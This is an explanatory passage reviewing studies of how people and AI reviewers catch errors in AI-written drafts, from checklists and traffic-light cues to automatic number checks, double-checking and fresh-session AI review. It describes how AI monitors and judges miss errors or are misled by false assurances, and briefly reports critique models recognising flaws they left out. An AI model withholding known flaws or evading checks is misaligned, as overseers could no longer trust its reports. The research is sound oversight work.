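The list would miss an error in the study itself. If the study reported market growth of 12% and its publisher later corrected the figure to 7%, a summary that repeated the 12% would still pass all five checks. A sixth check could cover published corrections, but a longer list gives people more reason to skip part of it.

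No published trial appears to have given people a checklist like this for AI-written text and counted the errors they caught and the false corrections they made. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an instruction to verify a manuscript's content raised AI reviewers' detection of 145 known errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. These figures are averages across two models, both now old, and are weak evidence of how people would respond.

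### Marking likely errors in the draft

A designer can mark the suspicious parts of a draft instead of giving people a list. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this in a field experiment, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. They had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

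One group saw possible errors marked in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of things the prompt had mentioned but the draft had left out. A second group saw these marks and purple ones on text that was probably right because it matched the prompt or known sources. A third group saw no marks.

People without marks missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second than people with marks. These relative figures don't show what share of the errors people caught. For omissions, people detected 17% without marks, 54% with the orange and blue marks, and 48% with all three colours, so they overlooked about half even when the missing items were listed below the draft.

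Using all three colours raised the time spent by 43% in the first task and 61% in the second. With only the orange and blue marks, the increase was not statistically significant. Marking text that is probably right therefore added time without visibly increasing the number of omissions found.

The tool was hypothetical, and people helped to prepare the marks. A real tool would miss more errors and raise more false alarms. The article gives no rate of false corrections. The researchers also planted some errors and left them unmarked, but the article doesn't report results for those errors separately, so readers can't tell whether marks draw attention away from the rest of the text.

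Afterwards, the three groups agreed about equally that they were more aware of which errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. It may also be that people relied on the marks to find errors and learned little that they could use on an unmarked draft.

Showing people the relevant evidence can save time but may narrow what they look at. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers with the full source document, selected passages from it, or an AI's explanation. Passages and explanations made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy, but for answers that were lists or summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the full document. People who saw the explanations also had more trust in the AI that wrote the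 answers.

### A traffic light for AI advice

The researchers who had tested AI-trained physicians in Pakistan with planted errors then tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports their 2026 randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

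The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it in general. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

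Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. But reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning against an expert rubric, so the result can't be converted into an error detection rate.

The trial also can't show which cue helped, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The traffic light seems more likely, since the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and so could not help physicians tell the flawed recommendations from the sound ones. The benchmark might still have made them more willing to act on an amber or red light. Separating the effects would require two more groups, each shown only one of the cues.

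If all three models behind the traffic light make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation and may be more confident in it than with no light.

### Offering a check or running it automatically

A check that people have to start themselves may never happen. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some people accepted a chatbot's answers without checking them, although they had fact-checking tools. Others checked by asking the same chatbot.

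*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) measured the difference between offering a check and running it automatically, with AI agents instead of people. The agents revised scientific papers using the underlying data. For every number they wrote, they also had to write a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. The check reruns the recipe and compares the result with the printed number. If the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe gives 81.8%, the agent receives a message with the recipe's value.

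The researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| Check offered as a tool | 2.96 |
| No check, but some edits refused at random | 2.71 |
| Audit by a stronger AI at the end | 0.12 |
| Automatic check | 0 |

Offering this model the check had almost no effect on the planted errors. Running the check automatically removed every one, whether it blocked faulty edits, only sent a message, or filled in the number itself. Random refusals, which made the agent stop and try again without indicating what was wrong, left most of the errors in place.

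Other models did better when the check was optional. Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one planted error in seven, and Claude Opus 5.5 left none. Both took five to six times as many steps per paper as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci did not record whether these models used the check, or test them without it, so the models might have found the errors by working more thoroughly. When the check was automatic, neither model left any planted errors.

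The planted errors suited the check because each affected number already had a correct recipe. In one of the agents' own errors, a paper listed 14 data series, but only 12 were distinct because two were variants of others. The recipe also gave 14, so the number passed the check.

The most useful lesson for people is that running checks automatically raises *u*, the share of checks carried out, to 100%, whether a human or an AI is doing the work. A person can still dismiss the warning that a check produces. The agents corrected flattering errors even when the lead author's instructions told them not to weaken the paper's headline results, but a person whose bonus depends on the market report may be less willing to do so.

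False alarms could also be a bigger problem for people than for agents. In a separate sample of numbers that agents had written, the check flagged 12 of 13 errors but also 24 of 193 correct numbers, so two out of three flags were false. An agent can investigate every flag, but people may start dismissing them. An AI tool that automatically reviews clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics gives more direct evidence of how people respond.

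Automatic checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In early runs of PaperAnchor, the check did nothing if it exceeded its time limit, and it missed edits that the agent made by an unexpected route. Both failures looked the same as a pass. Someone who has learned to rely on warnings would take the lack of one to mean that the numbers were right.

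## Giving the check to a second person

Checklists and automatic checks cover only the kinds of error somebody anticipated. A second person may notice others because they know different things. For example, a colleague who once worked for a competitor in the market report may see at once that the competitor's sales figure is impossible, while the first person could miss this even after reading the draft carefully.

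A colleague who didn't write the prompt may also read the draft more literally, because they don't know what the prompter meant to ask for. They haven't already accepted a figure and built an argument on it. People also tend to judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else wrote it. But the colleague still reads the AI's answer before forming their own, so it can anchor them too. They can spot departures from the request only if they receive the request along with the draft.

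### How much two checkers can catch

Suppose two people check the same draft and each catches 40% of its errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook 60% × 60% = 36% of the errors, so together they catch 64%. In general, two checkers with detection rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ together catch

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

Now suppose each person works less carefully because the other is there, and catches only 20% of the errors. Together they miss 80% × 80% = 64% and catch 36%, which is less than one careful person would have caught alone. In this example, two checkers catch fewer errors than one careful person once each checker's rate falls below about 22.5%.

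If the two people miss exactly the same errors, the pair catches 40%, the same as one person alone. Most pairs probably catch between 40% and 64%, since some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each checker catches 70% of the easier half of the errors and 10% of the harder half, which is still 40% overall. Together they catch 91% of the easier errors and 19% of the harder ones. That makes 55% overall instead of 64%, even though neither has influenced the other.

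False corrections also add up. The cautious checker of the market report caught 4 errors but made 2 correct claims wrong, leaving 8 wrong claims. If an equally cautious and independent colleague then makes changes too, an average of 3.6 of the original errors remain, and the two checkers together introduce about 4 new ones. The second check therefore reduces the number of wrong claims only from 8 to about 7.6. It would help more if the colleague marked doubtful claims instead of rewriting them, so that someone could look up each one before changing it.

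### Relaxing because someone else is checking

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person makes up for too much reliance on automation. They found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid had not announced, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

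Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and gave six wrong instructions. The other instruments were always right, and participants knew this. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Pairs of independent, equally skilled checkers should have missed fewer than half as many events as individuals did, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected that difference.

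However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots could press the buttons. The co-pilots may have been too busy to help, so the result doesn't prove that anyone relaxed. A colleague who reviews a market report between meetings is much like the co-pilots.

Teaching participants about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference.

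In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected already, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

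The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same share of it and rated their own effort as high. The people working after the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. If so, a manager can't tell from the time someone spends on a second check whether they are paying attention.

Together, the robot and the person still found about 98% of the 96 defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The robot marked 91, and the person found an average of 3.3 of the other five. Because the person relaxed, the pair missed about one more defect. When the first checker is reliable, a careless second check only slightly reduces the total found, but it catches fewer of the errors the first checker missed, which are the reason for having a second check.

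People can also become less careful when another person has checked the work before them. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

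According to the research they cite, loafing is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what. As a precaution, each checker can hand in a separate list of errors before seeing the other's. The lists also give a rough estimate of how many errors the draft contains, which is the product of their lengths divided by the number of errors that appear on both. If each person finds four errors and two are on both lists, the estimate is 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, of which they have found six. The estimate assumes that one checker's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it, so it is too low when some errors are hard for everyone. In the example with easier and harder errors, it would average about 6.4 for a draft that contains 10.

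### Double-checking medicines

For decades, children's hospitals have required two nurses to check many medicines before a patient receives them. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of these independently, without telling each other what to expect. Two nurses completed a check for 94% of the 3,563 doses, but only 36 of the checks (1% of the doses) were independent. In the others, one nurse primed the other by sharing information such as the name of the drug.

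There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double check and 71 per 100 without one. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, so many were minor. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and settings, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

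Nurses could also ask for a double check when the policy didn't require one. Doses checked at a nurse's request had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses that one nurse checked alone. The difference remained significant after adjustment. Perhaps people check more carefully when a colleague who is unsure asks them to, though nurses may also have asked when they had more time.

Independent checks were so rare that the study could not show whether they work. In a small simulation trial by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. This gives some reason for hope, but the difference could be due to chance, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the errors.

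Reviews of the wider evidence are also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* includes 13 studies, only three of them randomised. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite an earlier review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than single-checking does. They also point out that studies often count a check as done once it is recorded, though the record doesn't show whether the check was independent.

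Zhao and colleagues report that nurses skip or shorten these checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the check isn't needed. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, nurses needed two signatures for each dose and used primed checks to get them. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

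### Colleagues reviewing AI-written code

Software teams provide the most data on people checking AI work that a colleague has submitted. A programmer proposes a change, often called a pull request, and others can inspect it before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the code changes. The number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

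This doesn't mean that reviewers were less careful with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, and drew about 9% more comments from people. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting, because the measure includes time a change sits in a queue.

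The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes as human review declined. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because people don't undo a change over a defect they haven't noticed.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared changes written by AI agents and by people in the same projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They report that 8% of reviews of AI-written changes involved only people, compared with 25% for human-written ones. These figures leave out changes that both people and AI reviewed, so the gap may overstate the difference in human scrutiny. The table includes those changes, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

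| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any review | 71% | 65% |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that were not commands to an AI or another tool | 66% | 94% |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of each kind of change, but about a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a fault. People may give such instructions after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all. Some of the other comments were short remarks such as "thanks", which are not evidence of scrutiny either. The comparison also does not adjust for the size of the changes.

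Other studies of review activity also have mixed results. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes in AI research projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of AI agents' changes and 91.0% of people's, after similar review times. Most rejections were due to circumstances such as someone else having already made the change, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't measure errors caught.

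Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, 29.3% would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. A reviewer can normally ask a programmer why a line is there, but someone who prompted an AI to write it may not know.

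People don't always do what they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling the code as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In another survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 27% of developers said that subtly incorrect code was a problem in about half or more of their reviews.

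Only the experiment by Singh and colleagues tested whether reviewers let wrong code through. The other studies measured activity or opinions, and none reports what share of the defects in AI-written code human reviewers catch. They suggest that a typical AI-written change gets about as much human attention as other changes, but that growing volume can leave reviewers with less attention for each one.

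### Choosing the checker

A second person helps less if they are bad at the task. Hatton's code inspectors differed greatly in how fast they found faults, and people vary widely in how well they recognise faces, which matters when they review matches proposed by facial-recognition software.

According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgments with those of six algorithms. The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi argues that an average reviewer may be no better than the software, so organisations should measure how good their reviewers are.

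Reviewers who agree with an algorithm don't necessarily catch its errors, though. A poor recogniser who overrules a match will often be wrong. A good one should be right more often, but may also accept the same false matches as the algorithm if their judgements of faces are similar. Choosing reviewers for skill could therefore raise their detection rate but also make their errors overlap more with the algorithm's. A better test of reviewers would include pairs of faces that the algorithm has wrongly matched.

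The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check some face matches. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Act treats biometric identification as high-risk and that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

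The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

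Two people who verify a match separately can still both be anchored by the algorithm's answer, because they know it has already picked out this face. Hiding each person's verdict from the other would at least prevent the kind of priming seen in Sydney. Including some matches known to be false would show whether either person is really checking.

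## Having AI check AI drafts in a fresh session

A colleague may not have time to read a market report, but an AI can review it within minutes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, describes a version of fresh-session review with four steps:

1. Copy the finished draft out of the conversation that produced it, leaving behind the instructions, earlier versions and explanations.
2. Open a new conversation and paste in the draft. If the assistant can remember earlier conversations, turn that feature off.
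3. Ask for errors. Song's prompt asks whether the facts are right, whether the text contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether readers could misunderstand it and whether anything important is missing. For each problem, the AI has to give the location, a description, the severity and a suggested fix.
4. Judge each finding, then correct the draft.

### Why a new conversation might help

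The conversation that produced a draft also contains the AI's earlier reasoning and choices. Song argues that this material anchors the AI, so it defends the draft instead of examining it. A new conversation removes that material. It also presents the draft as text from the user, so the AI no longer treats it as its own.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or in their own reply, which they then continued. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in a model's success rate when the mistake is in its own reply. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open-source models was 64.5%.

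All 14 were non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. Reasoning models, which now include most leading assistants, had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to the examples used to train non-reasoning models, which seldom show a mistake followed by its correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%.

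Tsui's experiment also differs from a review requested in the same conversation. The models had to interrupt their own reply without being asked to check it, and Tsui had planted the mistakes. When models saw errors they had made themselves, presented as if they came from the user, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that invented a sales figure may therefore accept it in a new conversation too.

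Song argues that opening a new conversation differs from putting a draft away overnight, because a model carries nothing from one session to the next, however much time passes. The new conversation changes only the text the model receives. By this argument, leaving the old conversation open overnight would achieve nothing, because the model would receive the same text in the morning. Song cites the failure of a second review in the same session as support, but that review followed the first without a delay, so it did not test waiting.

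### Fresh and same-session reviews compared

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 drafts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a program for counting business days count Saturday. The same model reviewed every draft three times in each of four ways.

Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of a review's findings that match a planted error:

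F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

A review gets a high F1 score only if its precision and recall are both high. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column of the table can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Review | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
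| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Song claimed that fresh-session review of the draft alone beat all three alternatives. Song later withdrew two of those claims, including the claim that it beat a single review in the same session. The original tests had used only the first of the three runs, the only one in which fresh-session review ranked first.

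Song also could not confirm that the findings from one of the same-session runs were the model's unedited output, because the script that wrote the run's result files already contained 92% of the findings word for word. That run had the lowest score of the three. Excluding it raised the same-session average and left a gap of 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

Fresh-session review still did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). In the second review, the AI could still see its first one, and a smaller share of its findings were right. Language may explain part of the gap, because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones were in Korean. But the scoring program matched findings partly by Korean keywords, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

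Someone who has already asked for one review should therefore probably start a new conversation for the next, instead of asking "Anything else?" The evidence doesn't show that the first review needs a new conversation.

### What the reviewer should see

An AI reviewer, like a human colleague, needs to see the original request to spot where a draft departs from it. In Song's experiment, reviews with the request scored lower than those without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057). Other experiments show that reviewers can miss problems when they don't have enough information.

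In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed short programs with one planted bug each. It found textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. When recognising a bug depended on rules particular to the program's field, and Claude did not have the specification, it caught the bug between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the bug. Sometimes it reported a plausible concern instead of the real fault. Each experiment used only five programs, so the type of bug Claude missed matters more than the range.

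Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, varied the evidence more systematically. Six AI judges reviewed records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and tried to tell correct records from those with a planted error, such as a skipped laboratory check. Each judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of the matching correct records it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

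Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the agent's actions as well helped, and adding the hospital system's replies raised the score by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and lowered the score for misreported medical values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning could repeat the wrong value. For a market report, this suggests giving the new session the request and the sources but not the first AI's explanation of its choices.

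It also helps to read the reviewer's comments, not just its verdict. In 9 of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the reviewer had noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

### Assurances that the reviewer believes

A draft can contain claims about its own quality, such as a note that all figures match official statistics. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI code auditors treat such claims. The auditors looked for security flaws in short pieces of code and were given notes from a tool that inspects programs without running them. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing one as missing (a false alarm).

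Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in 5 of 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. The answers of one model, deepseek-chat, suggest that false assurances did more harm because the model often didn't check them, even though it could usually recognise that they were false. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When a separate request told it to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances.

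Liu and Gao also tried an answer-first version, in which the model audited the code without the notes and then reconsidered its answer with them. This made true notes slightly more useful, but accuracy rose by only about 5 points when the assurances were false. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the gain was not significant on new code.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, and the audit then began with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On code not used to develop the method, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance.

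The user can apply the same idea by deleting assurances from the draft before pasting it, or by asking in a separate request whether each assurance is true.

### How much one reviewer misses

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used real mistakes by AI agents rather than planted ones. They collected 90 code changes agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck.

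Three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed each change at three levels of effort. They had the bug report and the code, and could write and run their own tests. Opus at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, while Haiku at low effort did worst, accepting 78%. All three accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort, although the difference for Sonnet was not statistically reliable.

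Across all nine combinations, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. By the researchers' count, about one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, about half of the rejections would be false alarms.

The true performance may be better than this, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Accepting those 32 could have been reasonable.

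### Whether more reviewers help

A user can check a draft in several new conversations or with several models. As with human checkers, the extra checks help less if they miss the same errors.

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak mentions a similar test by a University of Chicago group across eight fields, where the best arrangement found 71.6% of planted errors.

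However, pooling the systems' comments also gives people more to read. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, while the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on the same 30 drafts as before. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may only reflect that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer.

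The two models' misses were also far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Both models found 35 of those 85 errors (41%). Song's figures come from the first run, in which Claude did unusually well. Across all combinations of runs, pairs of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

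A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. About 7% of the false alarms from the other developers' models were incorrect claims that a feature or tool did not exist, according to an automatic classification that Song did not check by hand. A reviewing model might likewise reject a true claim in the market report about a product launched after the model's training ended.

Scientific reviews give another measure of overlap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that people and AI models had made of 82 papers. The overlap was 21% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had. This favours adding an AI reviewer to human ones over adding a second AI to the first. (Journals often choose reviewers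 with different expertise, which would help to explain why the people overlapped so little.)

In Ghafouri's clinical study, combining all six judges raised the score only slightly, from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to the judges making largely the same errors. Different scoring methods may also help explain the contrast with Litvak. Litvak counted only the errors caught, and pooling lists of findings can't lower that number, but Ghafouri's score falls when judges flag correct records.

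Adding a different kind of check helped more. The judges caught 87% of the planted errors by majority vote, a program that applied fixed rules caught 71%, and together they caught 97%. But the test couldn't measure how often the program wrongly flags correct records, because Ghafouri had chosen the correct records partly for passing it.

Reviewers should probably not see each other's findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small test of code review in which a single pass found planted defects 14 times out of 24. Two passes found them 18 times when the reviewer saw another model's list of findings, and 22 times when it did not. The test used only eight cases, and none of these differences remained significant after correcting for that.

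Giving each session a different task may work as well as adding another model. Song reports that one fresh session found 15 errors in a draft of the *Cross-Context Review* paper, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables. A later session that focused on the references found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier session had missed.

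### The person who receives the critique

A fresh-session review produces a list of possible errors, and somebody has to decide which are real. OpenAI studied this before ChatGPT existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. Some people evaluated each summary with eight of these critiques, and others did so without help.

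OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries when they had AI critiques. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, they spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, so they still missed more than half even with help. The models also showed signs of recognising flaws that they left out of their critiques, so a short critique doesn't mean that the model detected no other flaws.

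OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code than the reviewers did.

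Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. People working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT reported the most, and reviewers who edited its critique were in between. These reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They improved the critique mainly by removing bad findings, as the user has to do in the last step of a fresh-session review.

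OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other reviewers preferred critiques by people working with AI to critiques by unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a substantially lower rating in 6% of cases. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports on these answers did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

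Later research is less encouraging about people who know little about the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

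In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall either. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that these people probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and the person with a report on an unfamiliar market has little of it to begin with.

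Critiques can also anchor people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people received the same AI critique of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who worked separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the closer ratings may be chance, but a user can guard against anchoring by noting their own doubts about a draft before reading the AI's critique.

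The reviewer's severity labels are only a rough guide to which findings to check first. In Song's second study, reviewers from other developers labelled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false alarms. (Some of those false alarms may have been real defects that Song had not planted.)

An AI checker can correctly identify a problem but suggest a poor fix. In a study of 300 open-source projects, Zhong and colleagues found that accepted suggestions from AI reviewers increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people did. The user can accept the finding but write the fix themselves.

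## People draft and AI checks

The person can also write the draft and have the AI look for errors. Someone who knows a market well could write a report on it, then ask an AI which figures look wrong and what is missing.

When people draft and AI checks, they work out an answer before seeing the AI's feedback, which is the main advantage of answering first. If the AI misses an error, they are no worse off than if they had worked alone, provided they wrote as carefully as they would have without it. People who expect the AI to catch their mistakes may write less carefully.

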